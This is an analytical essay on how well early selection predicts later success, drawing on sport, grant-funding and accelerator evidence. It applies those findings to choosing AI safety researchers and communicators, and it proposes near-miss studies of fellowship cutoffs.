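The effect is largest among teenagers competing for places on selective teams, as the explanation predicts. It is smaller in female sport, where Smith and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.25. Researchers have not found it in golf or shooting, which depend less on size and strength. Some clubs have far larger imbalances. *Appreciating Factors Beyond the Physical in Talent Identification and Development* reports that 53% of 3,012 male soccer players at FC Barcelona had birthdays in the first quarter and 6% in the last.

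The averages may be somewhat too high because journals are more likely to publish striking results. When *Relative age effects in Rugby union and Rugby league* corrected for this, the odds ratio for male players fell from 1.99 to 1.32.

Birth month presumably has almost nothing to do with adult talent, so a surplus of January birthdays among selected players suggests that selectors are missing good players born later in the year. But a youth coach who wants to win this season isn't making a mistake by picking the older boys, who are better for now. To show that selectors misjudged players' potential, researchers need to know how those players' careers turned out.

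### The hockey players teams drafted too early

In the National Hockey League (NHL) draft, teams take turns choosing young players, most of them about 18. A player's position in the draft is therefore a forecast by experts with a lot of money at stake. In *Born at the Wrong Time*, Deaner, Lowen and Cobley (2013) compared these forecasts with the careers of 2,736 Canadian-born players, excluding goaltenders, drafted between 1980 and 2006. If the teams had judged everyone fairly, players chosen at the same point in the draft would have had equally good careers on average, whatever their birthdays.

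| Birth months | Share of players drafted | Share of these who played 400 games | Places drafted too late, compared with January–March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 36% | 13% | – |
| April–June | 30% | 18% | 20 |
| July–September | 20% | 21% | 45 |
| October–December | 14% | 25% | 43 |

Hockey teams drafted players born from January to March too early. Players born in the second half of the year had careers just as long when drafted more than 40 places later, which is well over a full round in a 30-team league. At the same draft position, those born in the second half played an estimated 160 more games, or about two seasons. The bias was about as large among the first 30 picks, and it didn't shrink over the 27 years studied, although researchers had described the relative age effect in hockey since the mid-1980s and a bestselling book had made it famous.

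The players whom teams overrated were younger than some others in the same draft. The draft uses a different cutoff, September 15, so players born from October to December were, on average, about two months older than the January players who became eligible at the same time. Deaner and colleagues think the bias came from the players' histories. Scouts follow players for years, and a boy who was big for his age group at 13 is more likely to have joined the best junior teams. That may make him look better at 18, even after his size advantage has disappeared.

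Another possible explanation is an "underdog" effect, in which younger players develop better work habits because they have had to struggle. There was little direct evidence for it, and even if it were real, the teams would still have been wrong about how good these players would become.

The forecasts were biased but still had some predictive value. Of the first 100 picks in each draft, 30% played at least 400 games, compared with 7% of later picks. Some of this gap arose because teams gave more chances to players they had drafted early. Among players who scored at the same rate, one drafted 100 places later played about 69 fewer games.

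Studies of other sports don't all find the same bias. *Contextual factors and sporting success* followed 1,552 Jamaican track and field athletes who had reached junior finals at 18 or 19. Of those born in the first quarter, 24% later competed at senior level, compared with 14% of those born in the last. In *The relative age effect and transition rates across a national soccer program*, boys born in the first quarter were the least likely to move up from youth teams to the senior national team (17%, against 20% for all boys). Among girls, those born in the last quarter were the least likely to move up (25%, against 30% for all girls). So although the hockey study shows that experts can keep making a serious mistake for decades, we can't conclude from it that the oldest in every selected group are overrated.

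### Do top juniors become top seniors?

Even if selectors are fair, early results might be a poor guide to later ones. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Successful Juniors and Successful Seniors are Two Disparate Populations* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2023) combined studies that followed 38,383 successful juniors forward with studies that traced 22,961 successful seniors back. The athletes came from every Olympic sport and Australian football.

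The last column of the table shows the share of people who succeeded at both ages, out of everyone who succeeded at either. This overlap is I = 1 / (1/P + 1/S − 1), where P is the share of top juniors who became top seniors and S is the share of top seniors who had been top juniors.

| Junior age group | Level at both ages | Top juniors who became top seniors (P) | Top seniors who had been top juniors (S) | Overlap (I) |
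|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest, mostly 17 to 19 | National | 41% | 60% | 32% |
| Oldest | International | 25% | 33% | 17% |
| Oldest | International medalist | 16% | 31% | 12% |
| One group younger | International | 11% | 18% | 7% |
| Two groups younger | International | 6% | 10% | 4% |

An official who backed only the juniors competing internationally in the second-oldest age group would have missed 82% of the future senior internationals. Forecasts improve a lot as juniors get older, partly because less time is left for things to change. They are also more accurate about who will reach national level than about who will reach international level, where places are scarcer.

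The overlap between successful juniors and successful seniors would be small even if officials could predict perfectly who would succeed. Many sports hold junior championships every year or two in several age groups, while athletes at a senior championship range from their late teens to their late thirties. Güllich and colleagues calculate that the medalists and finalists of as many as 30 junior championships may compete for places in the same senior final, so most of them cannot reach it.

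A separate meta-analysis, *Quantifying the Extent to Which Junior Performance Predicts Senior Performance*, found an average correlation of 0.15 between junior and senior performance. The correlation was 0.22 for the oldest juniors, which means the better of two juniors would also be the better senior in 57 of 100 pairs. It was about zero for the two youngest age groups.

It is less clear whether some sports are more predictable than others. The correlation was 0.17 in sports measured in centimeters, grams or seconds, and 0.11 in games such as tennis and soccer, but this difference could be chance. Among the oldest juniors, 35% of the successful ones in individual sports later reached the same level in senior competition, compared with 14% in team sports. But 50% of successful seniors in team sports had been successful juniors, compared with 30% in individual sports. The studies covered different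 sports and countries, which may explain why these results conflict.

### What a small overlap proves

Take 100,000 juniors, of whom 1,000 are elite. Later, 1,000 of the 100,000 become elite seniors, and 100 people are in both groups.

| | Elite as seniors | Not elite as seniors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite juniors | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Other juniors | 900 | 98,100 | 99,000 |

A program that backed only the elite juniors would miss 90% of the elite seniors. By the overlap formula, the two groups are 95% different, because 1,900 people were elite as juniors, seniors or both, and only 100 of them were both. But 10% of elite juniors became elite seniors, compared with 0.9% of the others, which made elite juniors 11 times as likely to do so. If junior results had no predictive value, only about ten people would be in both groups.

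Most elite seniors come from the larger group because it has 99 times as many people. The junior results in this example predict senior performance quite well by the standards of hiring. Under the normal model, a correlation of about 0.43 between junior and senior performance would produce this table. The structured interview, the best predictor in the revised table of hiring methods, has an average validity of 0.42.

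Güllich, Barth and colleagues extend the argument beyond sport in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (*Science*, December 2025). Their review draws on 19 datasets with 34,839 adults at the top of their fields, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers. They conclude that top young performers and top adults are nearly 90% different people in international sport and chess, as are top secondary school students and top university students.

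The computer scientist Alex Dimakis accused the review of the base-rate fallacy in a post quoted on bubbles.town, since most top adults will come from the larger group who did not excel early, almost regardless of how well early results predict adult success. The review does report that, across seven samples totalling 1.8 million athletes, those who had reached a junior international championship had odds of reaching a senior one 49 times as high as everyone else's.

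That is hard to reconcile with the review's advice that top early performance "is not a sensible selection criterion". In the example, a program with 1,000 places and no other information would get 100 future elite seniors if it took the elite juniors, and about nine if it chose at random from the rest. It would make a serious mistake only if it then refused to consider anyone else, because 900 future elite seniors would still be outside the program.

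The odds ratio of 49 seems inconsistent with the correlation of 0.22, probably because they are based on different groups of people. The odds ratio probably comes from comparing elite juniors with everyone who plays a sport, including hobbyists, and the correlation from studies that mostly cover athletes who were already good.

Overlap percentages also depend on the sizes of the groups. The review reports that children in the top 1% on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. If every one of those children had become a top earner, the groups would still have been 80% different, because there are five times as many top earners. If test scores had nothing to do with earnings, the groups would have been about 99% different. Because the reported figure is rounded, it is consistent with no relationship, but also with the high-scoring children being nearly twice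 as likely as average to become top earners.

### Did the best start slowly?

More surprisingly, the *Science* review by Güllich and colleagues reports that the very best adults had performed worse early on than those just below them. As teenagers, 508 world-class athletes had performed worse than 420 athletes who peaked at national level. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had fewer early citations than nominees who never won. The world's top three chess players over the past decade had ratings 62 points lower at age 14 than those who ranked fourth to tenth, although this comparison has only 24 players.

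World-class athletes also took up their main sport later, practiced it less while growing up, and on average spent nine years playing two other sports. If practice followed a bell curve in both groups, then in 100 pairs with one athlete from each group, the world-class athlete would have practiced other sports more in about 64 and progressed more slowly at first in about 62. Successful juniors had instead started early and concentrated on one sport. In science, 45 German Nobel laureates had taken longer to get their first professorship, and had studied or worked in more fields, than 307 winners of the country's highest national science award.

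The review's possible explanations are that trying different fields helps people find the one that suits them, teaches them how to learn, or protects them from injury and burnout. But none of these comparisons can show that specializing early holds anyone back. For this reason, Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* warns parents and coaches against slogans such as "Early success hurts you."

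The main criticism is that studying only elite performers can distort the results. Michel Nivard, quoted in the Danish blog Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance can be positively related in the whole population but negatively related among the elite, purely because of selection. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes a similar case using simulations and data from chess and athletics. The same problem makes height look irrelevant in professional basketball.

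Güllich and colleagues reply that range restriction and regression to the mean could not produce a negative relationship. They are right in the simplest case. If early and adult performance follow the normal model with a correlation of 0.30, and researchers study only the top 1% of adults, the correlation falls to about 0.10 but stays positive.

The correlation between early and adult performance can turn negative if early success also helps people get into the elite group. Suppose the data included only athletes in the top 10% for early and adult performance added together. The same trade-off as in basketball would then turn the correlation of 0.30 into about −0.52. Real selection is much less extreme, since the studies define elite athletes by their adult results. But those results can depend partly on an early reputation. NHL teams gave extra games to players they had drafted early, so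 a former junior star may keep a place in a top league that a late developer with the same ability would not get.

The slow start of the very best could therefore be real, an effect of selection, or both. Either way, it describes people near the very top, so it gives a selector no reason to prefer a weak beginner to a strong one.

### Head starts in AI safety

AI safety trainees are adults, so physical maturity can't explain much about them, but a head start in the field may be the closest counterpart to an early birthday. One applicant may have discovered AI safety two years ago at a university with an active student group, found a mentor there, and asked a well-known researcher for a reference. Another may have discovered it four months ago in a city where nobody works on it. The first will probably write a better application, even if the second would become the better researcher.

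Such an advantage could shrink quickly. When they apply, the first person has had six times as much exposure to the field as the second (24 months against 4). Five years later, if both stay, the ratio is about 1.3 (84 months against 64). But by then the first may have done two fellowships that the second did not get into, just as the player born in January has played for better junior teams.

Evidence supports parts of this story. MATS's streams favored returning applicants and those with referees from AI safety organizations, and its scoring formula includes a multiplier that favors directly relevant experience. So a head start seems to help people get in, though MATS's data can't separate its effect from that of the ability or motivation that may have come with it.

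AI safety selectors may give a head start too much weight, but this is still conjecture. The hockey study could show such a bias for birth months because it compared players whom teams had rated equally and found that those born in some months had better careers. For referees, MATS has made only a short-term version of this comparison, using mentor ratings. It found no sign of bias in either direction, but the same familiarity with the field may impress both mentors and reviewers, and a ten-week program is too short for a late starter to catch up.

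The analogy is also imperfect because nobody chooses a birthday, whereas people who found AI safety early may have done so because they were more curious or cared more about it. Those qualities could help them for decades. A hockey team that marked down players born early in the year would have made better choices on average, but a program that simply marked down trainees for early exposure might make worse ones.

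A fellowship could run the hockey test on its own records. It would ask applicants when they first studied AI safety, how much mentoring they had received and how they knew their referees, then compare the later work of people who scored the same but had different head starts. If the newcomers did better, the scores had given too much weight to experience. A program would need two groups of about 165 people, more than three cohorts the size of MATS's, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between January and December players (13% against 25% reaching a milestone).

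The findings on specialization are an even less certain guide. They might suggest giving more credit to a physicist or lawyer who comes to AI safety late, which is the opposite of what MATS's multiplier does. But the Nobel laureates with broad backgrounds were compared with other eminent scientists, while a physicist applying to a first fellowship competes with beginners.

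## Does early work show who will become an influential communicator?

AI safety also needs journalists, policy writers, video makers, and campaign organizers who shape how others understand the risks. Their early work is easier to judge than a researcher's because an article or a short video is close to the finished product. Program staff can watch a video and see within days how many other people watched it. It is much harder to tell whether the next video will reach anybody, or whether viewers will do anything differently afterwards.

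### How programs choose communicators

Tarbell funds journalists to cover AI and places them for nine months in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and Time. According to Mediabistro's *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*, applicants for 2026 sent a CV, short answers and one to three writing samples. The next steps were a timed writing task of two to four hours and interviews with Tarbell's staff and possible host newsrooms. The timed task is a standard work sample, but the program probably rejects most people before any interview, since a Tarbell employee's post, *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (2025), mentions more than 2,000 applications to vet.

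Tarbell hopes its fellows will lead public debate, draw attention to policy proposals and hold AI companies to account, all of which are hard to count. *The Case for Journalism on AI* (2025), also by a Tarbell employee, acknowledges that the impact of a single article is difficult to measure.

The Frame Fellowship, a residential program in San Francisco, trains people who make videos and other social media content. Co-founder Akshyae Singh (2026) reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the first cohort had 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants. In eight weeks they produced over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. Many fellows' audiences grew two- to twelvefold, and 60% of fellows received funding, contracts or partnerships afterwards.

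These figures don't show who the best communicators were. Singh gives no breakdown by fellow, and a twelvefold increase could mean going from 500 followers to 6,000. The follow-on funding also came partly from Frame's network, since ControlAI, one of the organizations that backed fellows, was a partner of the program.

For its second cohort (September to November 2026), Frame Fellowship looked for communication ability, initiative, expertise, earlier involvement in AI safety and a distinct style, and considered how much each person would benefit. Its *Meet the Fellows* (2026) introduces the 14 people it chose, including a two-time winner at the Cannes Lions advertising awards, a former CNBC correspondent and the founder of a media company with over a million subscribers. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, which funds creators, likewise favors people who "already have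 a following". Choosing people with a track record is a sensible way to get experienced people working on AI safety quickly, but, like scoring past publications, it offers little help in spotting a talented beginner.

Programs also disagree about what communicators should communicate. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) introduces nine journalists who will investigate how AI affects their communities, and criticizes technology companies for promoting "extinction narratives". One of these journalists could become very influential and still look like a failure to a funder who wants the public to worry about extinction.

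### Eight versions of the same music chart

Even if a program could judge quality perfectly, it might not be able to predict reach. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using 48 songs by unknown bands and 14,341 participants, most of whom they recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads.

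The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among participants who could not see what others had picked. If quality alone determined success, each song would have had the same share in every world, apart from chance differences between participants.

The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share of downloads between pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 2%, 5% and 8% of the downloads in three worlds would have an average difference of 4 percentage points. The differences were larger between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with popular songs getting a larger share and unpopular songs a smaller one.

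The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded songs at the top, and the songs' success became more unequal and less predictable.

Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The best songs also had the least predictable share of downloads. If AI safety videos spread in a similar way, a program could reasonably reject applicants whose videos are poor, but it could not know which good videos would become hits.

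Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have marketing and media attention. Video platforms that recommend what is already popular probably resemble the second version of the experiment more than the first. But each song had only one chance in each world, while a video maker can try again next week.

Frame's fellows averaged about 24 pieces each in eight weeks. If success varied among their pieces as citations vary among physicists' papers, a creator's average over 24 pieces would correlate at about 0.92 with their lasting ability to attract an audience. That is far more than anyone could learn from a research fellow's first paper. The true correlation is probably lower, because a creator's videos share followers and often a topic, so their results are not independent. Still, a program looking for good video makers should probably ask for many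 short videos rather than one polished one.

### A hit that nobody expected

Even communicators themselves can find it difficult to forecast their own success. The team at AI in Context, the video channel of 80,000 Hours, expected its first long video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video, which told the story of *AI 2027*, a scenario about how advanced AI could lead to disaster, had 8.9 million views by the end of 2025. That is more than the estimated views of all 11 Frame fellows combined.

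| | *AI 2027* | *MechaHitler* |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Likes, as a share of views | 4% | 5.7% |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched, including staff time | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Before releasing the second video, the team warned that one hit was a poor basis for prediction and that people should expect regression to the mean. The second video got less than a third as many views as the first, but still 54 times the top of the range the team had expected for the first. So the first success was partly luck and partly something that carried over, such as the presenter, the production quality or the subscribers the first video brought in.

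The second video did better on the measures that seem closest to quality. People watched more of it and were more likely to click on it and like it. This may be because the first video reached more people who weren't already interested, which would lower its averages. Someone judging the videos by these percentages would have wrongly picked the second as the bigger hit.

The topic may explain much of the difference. The BBC and another YouTuber also made videos about *AI 2027* that did far better than their usual work. The team lists more than a dozen other reasons for its video's success, from the lighting to a newsletter that went to 500,000 people. Any of them could be right, but reasons are easy to find once a video has succeeded. A program that admitted someone because of one viral video could be rewarding good timing or a good choice of topic, though choosing topics well may itself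 be a skill.

### What is a minute of attention worth?

Views are only a rough measure of influence, so Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to adjust them for quality. They used this formula:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for viewers with more influence, resources or relevant talent. Fidelity combines how important the message is with how well the video conveys it. It is set at 1 for the average video by Robert Miles, a longtime AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear.

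Suppose 100,000 people start a 12-minute video and watch a third of it on average, for a total of 400,000 minutes. Multiplying by weights of 6, 0.5 and 1 gives 1.2 million quality-adjusted minutes. The weights that Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles (12, 1 and 1) would give 4.8 million. If the video cost $10,000, that would be 120 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar with the first set of weights and 480 with the second.

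They estimated that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement would produce about 24, not counting production costs.

Critics objected to both the data and the weights. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, said the analysts had underestimated the watch time of his TikTok clips by a factor of ten. Using his figure and their estimate of his costs, the clips produced 160 unadjusted minutes per dollar rather than 18. Miles calculated that the analysts had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, because they had overstated his funding and left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about costs, since the analysts had tried to include the value of his unpaid time.

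The weights were at least as uncertain. Abramovitch and Chen gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi gave it 2.7. He was rating his own work, but even a neutral judge would have had little evidence on which to base a weight.

Abramovitch gave Miles's audience such a high weight mainly because he had asked around 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and they all mentioned Miles. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him, which is some of the most direct evidence that a communicator changed people's careers. But Abramovitch found most of these people at a San Francisco venue and a social event popular with the AI safety community, so he was unlikely to meet people elsewhere who had been influenced by other channels. Trazzi also pointed out that Miles had been making such videos longer than almost anyone.

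Abramovitch left out the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel because nobody in the same survey had named him. Chen wanted to include him because his audience is unusually powerful, even though few of his episodes are about AI safety. A program that looks only for dedicated AI safety communicators could miss people like Patel, who may influence the debate more than most dedicated communicators do.

When a commenter reranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, and the next channel had 36. Abramovitch thinks long videos are more likely to change what people do, while the commenter thinks the hundredth minute matters much less than the first, but neither has data on what viewers did next.

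Some evidence suggests that the number of people who act on a video doesn't closely follow its view count. According to Trazzi, a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to contact their political representatives led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. A video with a similar request on a much larger channel, Rational Animations, got far more views but led to fewer emails. He thought this was because Siliconversations devoted its whole video to the request. If so, the number of emails reflects the video's purpose more than its maker's talent.

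80,000 Hours is similarly unsure how valuable its video views are. It estimates that an hour spent watching its videos is between 1/300 and 1/3 as valuable as an hour spent reading its website.

A more basic limitation of the estimates for predicting careers is that they cover only channels that exist and have attracted some notice. One commenter noted that an evaluation of AI safety videos as a whole would have to include the efforts that collapsed. Mox, the San Francisco venue, used an average of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to argue for a fellowship for 20 emerging creators. But that average comes from established channels, and many beginners will never do so well.

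The host of Doom Debates, which ranked near the bottom, objected that most of his show's value lay in the chance that it would grow enormously. When another commenter suggested accounting for growth, Abramovitch answered that many people would argue their own channels would grow, which would bias the estimates. He thought it fairer to measure past results, and described giving small grants and expanding what worked. His approach avoids relying on creators' optimism, but it will be slow to recognize someone whose audience takes years to build.

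Nobody seems to have published a follow-up study that compares early ratings of AI safety communicators with their later influence. Such a study would be easier than one of researchers because communicators' work is public, so rejected applicants could be tracked without a survey. Frame could record how its judges rated all 150 or so first-round applicants, then check in three years who was still publishing, how large their audiences were and whether policymakers or journalists cited them. With only 11 fellows, though, Frame would need several cohorts to learn much.

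### Do training programs overlook advocates?

In 2025, nearly all full-time AI safety fellowships trained researchers, although many leaders in the field said they also needed people who could run organizations, work with governments and speak to the public. Critics argue that research fellowships have become a general test of whether someone belongs in the field. People who fail it may conclude that they have nothing to offer, and employers may treat passing it as proof of commitment, even for jobs that involve no research.

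A fellowship that selects for research ability could miss most of the best communicators. Suppose it admits the top 5% of applicants by research ability, and research ability has a correlation of 0.30 with communication skill. Under the normal model, it would admit only about 19% of the applicants in the top 1% for communication skill. At a correlation of 0.50, it would admit about 36% of them.

Some people with hiring experience reply that it is easier to teach a technical person to manage than to teach a manager enough about the technology to set priorities. This is persuasive for research team leads but less so for journalists and campaigners, who need to understand the subject well but don't need to be able to do experiments. Colleagues of Aric Floyd, the former actor who presents AI in Context, credit the channel's success partly to his charm on camera and partly to his deep understanding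 of AI risk, neither of which a coding test would measure.

Missing good communicators also does less harm if they can succeed without a fellowship. Anyone can publish a video, and Miles paid for his early work himself. Newer programs such as Frame give communicators another way into the field, but these programs prefer people with an audience or an impressive career, so they could exclude beginners too.

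Organizers are easier to overlook because they have less work that a selector can look at. One of Frame's second-round fellows helped build the Sunrise Movement, an American climate campaign, and trained hundreds of its spokespeople. A selector could watch the advertisements he co-wrote, but to judge him as an organizer, they would have to find out what those spokespeople went on to do.

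## Does being chosen early itself produce later success?

A trainee whom a program rates highly gets a mentor, a reference and often a stipend. If that trainee later does well, the program may have recognized talent, or it may have supplied the advantages that made the career possible, much as extra coaching makes older boys on youth teams into better players. There are two paths from a rating to later success:

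- **Foresight:** talent → high rating, and talent → later success
- **Self-fulfillment:** high rating → place, mentor, reference and funding → later success

A program could rate its applicants, keep the ratings secret, and admit people at random. The ratings would still predict who did well if only the first path exists, but would predict nothing if only the second does.

Ratings can appear to predict success because being selected helps people succeed. Suppose a program rates 200 applicants at random and admits the 100 with the highest ratings. Without a place, 30% would get a job in AI safety, and with one, 60% would. Sixty of the admitted applicants and 30 of the others then get jobs, which gives the ratings an AUC of 0.65 even though they contain no information.

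### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Near-miss comparisons can separate the two paths. The last person a program admits and the first it rejects are probably about equally talented, but only one gets a place. A large difference between their later careers must therefore come mostly from admission. The table shows the share of applicants who succeed in two invented programs, with the same number of people in each row.

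| Applicants, by rating | Good ratings, useless program | Worthless ratings, useful program |
|---|---|---|
| Far above the cutoff | 60% | 52% |
| Just above | 44% | 52% |
| Just below | 40% | 32% |
| Far below | 24% | 32% |

In both programs, 52% of those admitted and 32% of those rejected succeed, so the programs look the same on those two figures. But the success rates in the two middle rows differ by 4 points in one program and 20 in the other. Economists call this comparison of the middle rows a regression discontinuity design when they also adjust for the way success rises with the score.

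### Grants that lead to more grants

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) made this comparison for scientists in the Netherlands, where the main research funder ranks recent PhDs and gives those above a strict cutoff about €250,000 each. To measure the "Matthew effect", the tendency of early success to bring more success, Bol and colleagues compared applicants one or two places above the cutoff with those one or two places below.

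| Later outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Within eight years, applicants who narrowly won a first grant had raised more than twice as much as those who narrowly missed it, a difference of about €180,000, not counting that grant. Neighboring applicants elsewhere in the ranking did not differ significantly, so the gap at the cutoff is unlikely to reflect ability.

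Part of the gap arose because the losers were less likely than the winners to apply again, although most of them stayed in academia and in the country. Of the losers who did apply, 25% won a mid-career grant, compared with 44% of the winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still won 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have had a mid-career grant instead of 10%, which would close about a third of the gap. If the extra applicants had instead won as often as the winners did, about half of the gap would close.

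The first grant had no visible effect on applicants' publications or citations. Higher-ranked applicants had more of both before and after the competition, but there was no jump at the cutoff in either period. Anyone who judged the reviewers by later grants or professorships would therefore have given them too much credit for foresight. Publications and citations would have been a fairer test, though the reviewers had already seen applicants' earlier records and may only have been predicting that productive people would stay productive. AI safety programs mostly count jobs, which, like grants and professorships, depend on other people's opinions.

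The reviewers probably had some foresight. The €180,000 jump is 40% of the €450,000 difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants, which leaves 60% to be explained by other factors, including real differences in ability.

The jump was smaller in a replication with 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) report that 26% of early winners later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of early losers. Among the 1,699 people closest to the cutoff, 20% of winners and 18% of losers did. They estimate that winning itself accounts for about 3 points of the 11-point gap, though with a sample of that size, the true figure could be from zero to about 7. Again, early winners applied more often, but reviewers did not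 give them better scores.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) found a similar pattern among 814 finalists for UK Medical Research Council awards. Winners later raised more money but did not publish more or receive more citations overall. Women who won received more citations than women who lost, but there was no significant difference among men. This evidence is weaker because the analysis adjusted for recorded differences, such as age and earlier funding, instead of using a cutoff. It also left out 45 losing finalists who had won an early-career award elsewhere. They were probably among the strongest losers, so leaving them out makes the award look more useful.

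### The losers who did better

A study of American medical researchers seems to contradict all this. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant with 623 who narrowly lost. They had applied between 1990 and 2005 for grants worth $1.3 million on average. Before the decision, the two groups were alike on all ten measures examined, including earlier citations.

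Among applicants who stayed active in the NIH system, the narrow losers later wrote better-cited papers than the narrow winners. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Both groups wrote about the same number of papers.

But losing also made people more likely to leave. Wang and colleagues estimate that one narrow loss led to a 12.6% chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system within ten years. The losers who stayed may have been unusually good, whether or not the setback taught them anything.

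Counting the people who left removes most of the paradox. Suppose 80% of the narrow winners stayed active, which would put the narrow losers at about 67%. If each remaining loser wrote 21% more hit papers than a remaining winner (16.1 divided by 13.3), then per 100 original applicants in each group, the 67 remaining losers would have written as many hits as about 82 winners, almost the same number as the 80 remaining winners wrote. This assumes that people who left the NIH system wrote no hit papers, which is too pessimistic, since some probably did research elsewhere.

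Wang and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation. They removed winners, starting with those who had written the most papers with the fewest hits, until the same share of each group remained, and the losers still did better. They call this test conservative, but it can fail if some strong winners also leave. In the example below, each group has 100 people and losing has no benefit. Strong scientists have a 30% hit rate, others have 10%, and everyone writes the same number of papers.

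| Group | Strong scientists | Others | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, winners or losers | 20 | 80 | 14.0% |
| Winners who stay | 12 | 48 | 14.0% |
| The same winners, minus ten of the weakest | 12 | 38 | 14.8% |
| Losers who stay | 20 | 30 | 18.0% |

In this example, winners leave for reasons unrelated to ability, while only the weaker losers give up. Removing ten weak winners makes the groups equal in size but doesn't restore the eight strong winners who left.

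Traag and colleagues think something like this happened. They also found that, among people who reapplied, narrow losers had better-cited work between the two applications than narrow winners. The difference disappeared when they included people who never reapplied, and when they looked at people who reapplied after ten years instead of five. One of the journal's reviewers thought the effect came from only one of the six funders.

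On the other hand, Wang and colleagues found no difference in records before the decision between the winners and losers who stayed. So if the losers who stayed were unusually good, their records hadn't shown it. Setbacks may help some people, but the evidence is too weak for a mentor to treat a rejection as a good sign. The evidence is stronger that many people close to the cutoff are as good as those who got in, and that some of them leave.

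### Programs that give more than money

A fellowship offers training and contacts as well as money, so grants may be a poor guide to its effects. *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) looks at these benefits separately in Start-Up Chile, a government program for new companies. Of the 3,258 applicants studied, 616 took part. Every participant got about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. In later cohorts, about a fifth of those who competed in a pitching contest also got into a "school", which offered monthly advice meetings, introductions to important visitors and publicity on the program's website.

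The study found no evidence that the money and office space helped on their own. The school, however, appeared to raise the average capital a company secured from about $37,000 to $112,000, and the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8.

The finding about money is weaker than it appears. Companies just above the cutoff were only about 16 percentage points more likely to take part than those just below, because some declined and the government made exceptions. Even if taking part raised a company's chance of survival by 10 points, survival rates would differ by only 1.6 points at the cutoff, which would be very hard to detect.

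The result for the school comes from 276 competitors, 59 of whom got in, and those above its informal cutoff were already more likely to have raised some money. Leatherbee was also on the program's advisory board during the research. Even if the effect is real, the companies may not have learned much, since the school's publicity alone could have impressed investors. The same worry applies to a MATS mentor's reference.

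The closest comparison to a research fellowship is a program the NIH ran to train young doctors during the Vietnam War. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, by Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, covers 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975. Participants were twice as likely to choose a research career as similar applicants who passed the first screening but didn't get in. They also published and won grants at higher rates, according to NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019). But the study doesn't compare applicants just above and below an admission cutoff, so some of the difference may exist because the selectors picked people who were already more likely to succeed in research.

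If AI safety fellowships have effects anywhere near this size, simply comparing how admitted and rejected applicants do later would make almost any selection process look good.

### A near-miss study for AI safety

Laura Thomas-Walters, who audited 17 training programs in 2026, proposed comparing applicants on either side of the admission cutoff. She would check who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and who had published. Both are usually visible online, so programs could use old application scores without running a survey. They would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores this way, and she advised removing names from the data.

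In the discussion that followed, a commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS go further and admit some of its best applicants at random for one round. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that some might leave if a lottery gave them people they didn't want. He added that good mentors are harder to find than good fellows. He also thought there was too little time left before very powerful AI to risk weakening a cohort or to wait for the results.

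Kidd's point about mentors is a strong argument against assigning fellows at random from the whole pool, but a weaker one against a lottery between the last two or three people a mentor would be happy to supervise. Mentors would still lose some control, but the expected loss is small if they can barely tell those people apart.

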